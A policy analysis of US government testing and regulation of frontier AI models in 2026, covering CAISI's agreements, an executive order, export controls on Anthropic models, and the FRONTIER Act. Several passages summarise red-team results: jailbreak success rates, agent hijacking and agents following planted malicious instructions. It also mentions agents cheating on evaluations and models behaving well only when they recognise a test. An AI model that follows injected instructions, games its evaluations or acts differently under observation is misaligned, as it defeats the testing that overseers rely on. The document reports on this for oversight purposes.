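CAISI tests models before release under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover further assessment after release and joint research.

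The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often in a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model usually refuses dangerous requests, so a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model has the knowledge to answer. Someone who stole the weights or found a way around the refusals would be able to use the model's full abilities.

What the testers do next depends on the danger:

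- Cyberattacks: The model attacks a practice target that contains a hidden string of text. It can get the text only by breaking in, which makes success easy to score.
- Biological and chemical weapons: Testers mostly use questions and harmless research tasks that require similar knowledge, since they can't have a model help make a real pathogen to see whether it works.
- Safeguards: Testers try jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and count how often they succeed.

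Experts from other agencies may take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security who regularly comment on the work. NIST says the aims are to share information, give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities, and drive "voluntary product improvements". The public learns only what CAISI or the developer decides to publish.

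If the results are bad, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release, or go ahead anyway. CAISI can warn the company and other parts of the government, but it has no power to stop the release. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary procedure for government access.

Developers have acted on CAISI's findings. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with another attack, the staff could take control of the systems the agent was using, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. But the repair was easy and OpenAI had every reason to make it. A voluntary agreement would be much harder to sustain if a finding called for months of delay.

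### What CAISI has published

The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. The model solved 32.5 percent of a set of public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, and in most cases they got answers that the model's built-in safeguards should have blocked.

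A month later the two institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. It solved 18 of 40 hacking challenges (45 percent), while the best earlier model tested solved 14 (35 percent). With so few challenges, each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a different set of similar challenges could easily have changed it by that much. The result suggests that o1 was better at hacking, but it is weak evidence of how much better.

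In September 2025, CAISI published a broader comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some of them private tests built with universities and other agencies. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

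The jailbreak figures are less informative about catastrophic risk than they look, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and a capable attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing. For a weapons threat, it is more important to measure what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

These reports are decent evidence that CAISI's staff know how to measure models. The staff use comparison models, test several kinds of ability, and separate what a model can do from how well it refuses. NIST also recommends in published guidance that evaluators analyze results with an explicit statistical model, which would help with small samples like the one in the o1 test. CAISI's research blog has an article on agents that cheat in evaluations, for example by finding a published solution to a hacking challenge online, which gives them a score that overstates their skill.

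The reports contain much less information about unreleased American models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models, but NIST's announcement does not name those models or give any results. Outsiders can't tell from it whether any model did badly, whether a developer changed or delayed a release as a result, or whether the testers had enough time. The 2024 reports don't supply this information, since they cover models that are now two years old.

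More recent publications have mostly covered Chinese models with downloadable weights. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test such models and has no partner's secrets to protect.

The center then suddenly stopped releasing its safety reports. ABC News reports that in August members of Congress began asking why, and that the center had not resumed by early November. The article contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash vehicles into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards.

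### Risks without an agreed test

In June 2026, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology argued that more staff and openness would not solve every problem, because some risks have no agreed measure. She was examining OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate loss of control and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Khan points out that neither has an accepted measurement, and that even cyber and weapons capabilities, where testing is more advanced, lack agreed methods.

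A hacking test has a clear outcome, since the model either retrieves the hidden text or doesn't. Loss of control is harder to test because it depends on how a model would behave when it had a real chance to evade its developer, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well for that reason alone. To test for recursive self-improvement, researchers would first have to agree on what to measure, such as the share of code that AI writes or the time saved on a research project, and the choice could change the result.

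This creates a legal problem as well as a scientific one. Khan argues that if the field cannot define something, a duty to monitor it cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. Suppose a law required developers to pause at "dangerous" self-improvement. A developer could choose an easy test, pass it, and truthfully report that it had complied.

OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods quickly, together with developers, academic researchers, security agencies and foreign partners. The firms would also supply many of the measurements. Khan worries that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. She argues that if industry writes the benchmarks under a neutral law, the result is in effect an industry regime.

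Khan accepts that some industry involvement is unavoidable because the companies have most of the technical expertise. She proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep the final say over the text. She also expects CAISI to hire from the companies it tests, and notes that OpenAI's proposal has no conflict-of-interest rules for such hires. NIST has fewer than a hundred people working on AI, so CAISI could struggle to challenge a method that a large developer had designed.

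Publishing test methods also has risks. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to do well on them, and a published list of dangerous biology tasks could help someone who wants to cause harm. CAISI could still publish how it builds and scores a test and keep the questions secret.

### The case for voluntary testing

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it gives the government access it might not otherwise have. Developers have given CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, which are among the most sensitive things they own. They might share less and involve their lawyers more if the tester could fine them for what it found. Similarly, American pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA because they are wary of telling the regulator that can suspend their licenses.

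Voluntary agreements are also faster than binding rules. An agency usually has to propose a rule, take public comments and defend the result in court, which can take years. CAISI and a developer can change an agreement whenever both want to, and NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. With a budget of about $10 million, CAISI finished its first 40 or so evaluations in well under three years.

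Cooperation also lets each side use the other's expertise while testing methods are still changing. Developers know their models and the latest testing methods, and government scientists have classified knowledge of weapons and cyber threats.

These are good reasons to have a voluntary program, but weaker reasons to rely on one alone. Pilots report to NASA voluntarily, but they still need a license and airlines still need certificates. A developer can stay out of CAISI's program, and one that expects a bad result has the most reason to do so. CAISI also depends on the companies' goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to avoid annoying them.

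OpenAI treats voluntary testing as a step toward mandatory testing. It proposes first giving CAISI the money, staff and secure computers it needs, and then requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before release. That order makes sense, but under this plan developers would have no duty to be tested until Congress had given CAISI those resources, which it might never do.

### What a statute would change

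Several members of Congress want to establish the center in law. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on June 18. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The bill would require the Commerce Department to maintain the center within NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The department would have to appoint a qualified director within three months and report to Congress each year on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. An administration could no longer quietly close the center, but it could still dismiss the director, because the bill doesn't protect the position from removal.

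It would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice president. Khan thinks a frontier evaluator's main constraint is the cost of experts who could earn far more in industry, rather than the cost of computing. Fifteen such experts would significantly strengthen a small office, but they would be a modest team for testing every major release.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year in funding, double the current ceiling, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that level "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, along with another to remove the cap on experts. He withdrew both and said the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for a floor vote. His June draft of the Great American AI Act would already have authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to the Office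 of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave testing voluntary, through agreements covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing standards, but would not have to get outside experts to validate the methods. Publishing evaluations would be optional.

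The confidentiality clause could make publication even harder. Information that a developer provides could become public only with its consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activity. Suppose a company gives the center an unreleased model, and tests show that it can seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The clause clearly protects the documents the company supplied, but it is less clear whether it also protects the center's own test results, which exist only because the company supplied the model. If it does, a state official who learned of the danger through the center could not use those results to regulate the company's related activity.

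Such a clause may make companies more willing to cooperate, because what they disclose can't be used against them. But Congress could protect trade secrets and still let regulators use evidence of a serious danger. As written, the bill would make the center more secure for five years, after which the whole section would expire unless Congress renewed it.

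## What did the June 2026 executive order add?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal security agencies a way to test frontier models before release if the developers agree. The tests cover only hacking risks. The order does not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The White House has not published the resulting testing procedure.

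Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models without the company's consent, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide.

### Why the White House moved

In April, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. One flaw in a widely used program can let an intruder into every organization that runs it, so a model that quickly finds many such flaws could help an attacker break into hospitals, banks and utilities at once. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. On May 5, CAISI added three more developers to its testing program, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for an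 administration that had put speed first.

Trump almost issued an order in May. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favored voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026). Then the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had left a White House AI post in March, led a last-minute push against the order with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and Trump backed off.

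The draft already ruled out a licensing regime. A commentary in the national security law publication Lawfare concludes that opponents objected less to coercion than to the government having any settled role. It also argues that blocking the order was self-defeating, because officials worried about a model would still seek access to it, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case.

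Trump signed a version of the order within about two weeks. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* calls it a major shift from the administration's earlier, more hands-off approach.

### What the order asks for

Much of the order is about defending computers. Agencies must strengthen federal systems, and the Treasury Department must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

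The part on frontier models is Section 3. As printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it sets up this sequence:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials.
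3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's access window of up to 30 days closes when the model goes to trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. Press accounts often describe it instead as a window before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days of access would still comply. Section 3 includes no procedure for a model that does badly.

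The order defines a frontier model by its hacking ability, while the FRONTIER Act uses the number of computing operations. The order's approach has the advantage that a small, efficiently trained model could qualify if it were dangerous enough. But a developer can't tell from a published number whether its model is covered, and has to ask. A model that could seriously help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also skilled at hacking, though CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. The order's benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model would try to evade its developer's control.

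CAISI has a small role in the order, which doesn't mention it by name. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a branch of Homeland Security, lead the work. They consult the Commerce Department, among others, through the director of NIST. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that CISA is fit for the job. The administration has removed a third of CISA's workforce and almost all of its senior career officials, and the latest White House budget would cut another $700 million from the agency.

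Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause reassured companies that the tests would not become a permit system, but it applies only to Section 3. Section 5 does not change the agencies' other legal powers, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The export letter to Anthropic

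On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model in the same class as Mythos with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. The Reuters article *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved the release.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company it needs an export license the published rules don't mention. Anthropic would need a license before giving access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those it employs. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

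The letter formally restricted only foreigners. But Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone late that Friday, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said the government believed there was a way to bypass, or jailbreak, the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. The company said that, with the safeguard bypassed, the model had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter and asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

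It's hard to say who was right about the danger, because the government published neither the letter nor its technical assessment. Anthropic and the administration were already in a serious dispute. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Without published findings, outsiders couldn't tell whether the dispute had influenced the letter.

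The legal basis was untested. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

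The firm found several problems with using them this way:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing, covered model weights.
- Customers use these models over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's own export office had taken the view that remote access to software is not an export.
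- Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.
- The military intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The courts may never rule on it, because Commerce withdrew the controls within three weeks.

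The Commerce Department lifted the export controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had made commitments on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he dropped the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The public still doesn't know what Anthropic changed or promised in return.

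### What the letter shows about ad hoc power

The episode is the best evidence that the federal government can stop a frontier model without a new AI law. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, far sooner than an agency could have written a rule. If the danger was as serious as Lutnick believed, that speed was valuable.

But an export law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk in general. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. A company that checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power grid. If a model escaped its developer's control inside an American laboratory, there might be no export to license.

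At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export office, said that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the rules didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

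Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to reopen access. So the outcome seems to have depended a good deal on which senior officials took an interest. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all.

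When a Republican asked about the agency's priorities, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". That is a fair point about regulation in general, but other developers could learn little from the Anthropic letter about which capabilities or weak safeguards would lead to the same treatment. If the Reuters source was right, even testing with the government and getting its approval had not protected Anthropic.

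Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide the statutory process that Anthropic called for. Anthropic said government officials should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

### Meta and the pressure to volunteer

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, the administration was pressing Meta to submit its own. On June 24, *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described Meta as the only major American developer without a CAISI agreement and called its talks with the Commerce Department tense. Hale (2026) used Meta's public reply as a headline, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

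Meta had stayed out for almost two years after Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements, with no known legal penalty, so taking part was legally voluntary. But officials did not treat a refusal as final. When Rep. Ami Bera asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

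After that remark, a large company would have reason to see the invitation as partly a warning. This could make voluntary testing more effective, since a developer expecting bad results would find it riskier to decline. But it also weakens the claim that cooperation is based on trust, and the threat depends on an export power that a court might reject.

Semafor reported that by August the White House planned to brief companies including Meta on the testing arrangement. Public reports don't show whether Meta ever signed the CAISI agreement.

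Zuckerberg did sign a separate voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, along with Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and posted its text online, which leaves open the possibility of writing these steps into law later. In November, ABC News reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

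### What officials finished in August

The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the testing arrangement. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not describe the arrangement's contents or say when companies would start using it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the official also gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

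Some of the material is classified under the order, including the benchmark and the threshold for coverage. The unclassified part should include the arrangements for trusted partners and the rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property when the government has a model. The White House chose not to publish that part either. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

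Reporters learned some of the arrangement's contents from people who had attended or heard about a White House meeting on August 4. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with limits on employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

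Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get. But it leaves less time to fix a serious problem, and by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. A model that never went on sale might not reach the government at all.

The arrangement excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and disclaims any restriction on them after release. This is a large gap because developers can't recall weights that people have already copied, so only a test before release could prevent a dangerous capability from spreading. But a voluntary American review would do little about open models from China, and it might put American developers of open models at a disadvantage. Nvidia, whose chief executive favors open models, had staff at the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It isn't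 known whether that influenced the exclusion.

Semafor's sources expected the arrangement to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the order may have changed who runs the tests more than what they involve. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still unpublished, and it appears to have remained so since.

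### How much needs to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Publishing the hacking benchmark would carry the same risks as publishing CAISI's test questions, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Publishing fresh results might also reveal systems that a model can break into and that nobody has repaired yet.

CAISI stopped publishing its reports. Officials had told it to pause them while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in June by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He accepted that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems, and he praised the NSA's expertise. But he asked the White House to let CAISI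 publish "to the extent possible", because its findings help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

The objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't tell whether the testing works. If the NSA set the threshold too high and a model as capable as Mythos escaped review, researchers would have no way to notice, and the first public sign of the mistake might be an attack. The Next Web calls the arrangement a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. Developers that the White House didn't brief have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms, and allied governments don't know whether they could qualify for early access.

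Security is a strong reason to keep the benchmark and recent results secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the procedure secret. An attacker would gain little from knowing who makes the decision, how long a review takes or what officials do after a bad result. The same goes for basic totals, such as how many models the agencies have tested and how many developers changed something afterward. Those totals would show whether the tests were taking place and having any effect, though not whether the tests were good.

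### Two proposals to strengthen the order

In October, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposed two changes that would keep the order's voluntary approach.

Liu's first concern is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu would have the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE, to assess the models. These centers are outside organizations that do long-term technical work for the government. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The government's FedRAMP program for approving cloud services divides the work in a similar way.

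These centers already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, which could matter when the whole review lasts at most 30 days. The centers would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which has contracts with them. They would probably be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure.

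Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on what an organization does, after consulting the NSA and CISA. These partners get early access to powerful models, which lets a bank or utility find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The order has no public criteria for choosing them, and in June the list for Mythos 5 was an annex to Lutnick's letter. With published criteria, a rejected applicant could at least point to a standard it had met. This would be the easier change to make, since NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

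## Which proposals require disclosure and incident reports?

Two linked House proposals, the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act that followed in July, would make frontier developers disclose their safety practices and report dangerous incidents. A separate House bill, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, covers only reporting and would have certain AI developers send reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

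### Binding duties in the June draft

The draft came out two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary reviews, as Mollenkamp noted in Roll Call. Its sponsors presented it in terms similar to the White House's plans. In their announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), they promise to protect Americans from emerging risks and keep the country in the lead.

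Most of the draft's 269 pages have little to do with catastrophic risk. The draft would fund AI teaching in schools, give researchers and small companies access to computing power, and order a study of federal rules that hold back AI innovation. It would also renew a law that, as Roll Call explains, lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. But the part on frontier models mattered most to many AI companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

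That part of the draft combined preemption of state law with new federal duties, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed verifier to check both the framework and their compliance with it. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

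The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, with most of the duties rewritten.

Obernolte's case that the bill is still pro-innovation depends largely on its narrow scope. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by his office, he says it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model without training it further would have no obligations under the bill's disclosure rules.

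### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
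| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

Revenue and spending both cover the previous 36 months, so $50 million averages less than $17 million a year. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them.

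A developer has to meet both the revenue and AI spending thresholds to move up a tier. A lab that has earned $40 million over the past three years and spent $3 billion on AI would stay in the lowest tier, because its revenue is $10 million short of the middle tier's threshold, even though its spending is three times the amount needed. It would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an auditor or an entry in the federal register, even if its models were as capable as those of a company in the top tier.

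This is a real gap because some labs raise billions from investors long before they sell much. The gap was wider in the June draft. A lab with $60 million in revenue and the same $3 billion in spending would have avoided the larger duties under that draft, but would face them under the bill.

The July bill covers less than the draft in other ways. The draft would have required a developer with $2 billion in revenue to use a licensed verifier, but the bill would require only the annual audit, which doesn't assess whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

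The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliates to stop companies from avoiding a tier by splitting up. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and it would be easy to fix.

The computing threshold has a similar ambiguity. Fine-tuning counts toward it, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 2 × 10²⁵ crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. It is less clear whether the original run counts when a small company downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly. If it does, the company might owe transparency and incident reports for a model it could never have afforded to train.

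### The safety framework

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that applies to each of their frontier models. The framework would cover nine subjects. A developer would have to explain what risk thresholds it uses, how it tests whether a model has crossed them, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risk, protects model weights, and responds to incidents. The other three subjects are recognized standards, updates to the framework, and internal governance.

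The words "comply with" matter most here because, under the bill, breaking a framework would be a violation punishable by daily fines. A company that publishes a framework voluntarily can break it and face little more than criticism.

But the developer still chooses its own thresholds, and fines for breaking a promise give it a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to keeping a model off the market if it gives a beginner any meaningful help with a pathogen takes on a much heavier legal burden than one that commits only to "consider appropriate mitigations".

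The bill would require the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation within 180 days of enactment, with a review every year. The strictness of the frameworks would depend heavily on those regulations, because the bill specifies which subjects the frameworks must address but not how demanding they must be.

A developer could also change its framework, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material modification. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model the next day and not explain the change until about a month later. The regulations might prevent the worst cases, and the public would at least learn of the change. The framework itself would be due a year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large, whichever came later.

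### The transparency report

Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, before or at the same time as making it available to outside customers. The government would not have to approve the report, so this requirement would not delay a release.

Some of the required disclosures are routine, such as the languages a model supports, the kinds of output it produces, and a way to contact the developer. The more useful ones are the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much third parties took part.

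But the only assessments the bill requires are those "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue". Every developer must publish a report, but only the larger ones must have a framework. If the lab with $40 million in revenue had none, it could arguably leave risk assessments, the most important content, out of its report and still comply.

The report is also required only when a developer deploys a model, which the bill defines as making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A lab that kept its best model for its own researchers would never have to publish a report on it. The bill partly covers this gap by requiring large developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, every three months unless the two agree on another reasonable schedule. This is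 one of the more important duties in the bill, since a developer usually has its most capable model in-house for some time before anyone else can use it. The lowest tier is exempt from this duty too.

The bill forbids developers from knowingly giving a false impression in a transparency report, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover the framework or incident reports, although lying to a federal agency is generally a crime.

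### What a developer could black out

Developers could redact their publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and to comply with other laws. Most of these grounds are sensible. For example, a framework that described exactly which questions a model's safety filter catches would help people get around the filter.

The ground for withholding details of risk-prevention mechanisms is much broader than the others, because a safety framework largely describes how a company prevents risks. A developer that used this ground freely could publish little more than the framework's headings.

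A developer that redacts material must state what kind of material it removed and why, keep the original for at least five years, and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. An official could then see whether the missing paragraph contained a security secret or an embarrassing test result, but outsiders could not.

The bill restricts redactions more tightly in reports by the licensed verifiers, where they must be "reasonably necessary". The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad, and the Under Secretary must answer within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for frameworks and transparency reports, which are the documents most researchers would want to read.

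### The annual audit

Each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the premises and take no copies. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the audit's result.

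The auditor would have to describe any material departures from the framework and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor wouldn't need a license, and the developer would choose and pay them. Financial auditing works in much the same way and has a long history of auditors reluctant to upset a client. A named lead auditor's signature and the disclosure of conflicts of interest would help somewhat.

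### The verifier and its test

For very large developers, an independent verification organization would judge whether the safeguards were adequate. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements to the text.

A verifier would have to show the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods. Once licensed and hired, it would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back or soften a bad report. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended corrections. The verifier would then have a week to say whether it thought the response was adequate.

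The bill's standard for all this is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet it if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The natural way to apply the test is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the total with the expected benefits, though the bill doesn't prescribe a formula.

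Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits, and its only danger is that it might help someone kill 10,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the possible loss is $100 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. It would still pass at any estimated chance below 20%.

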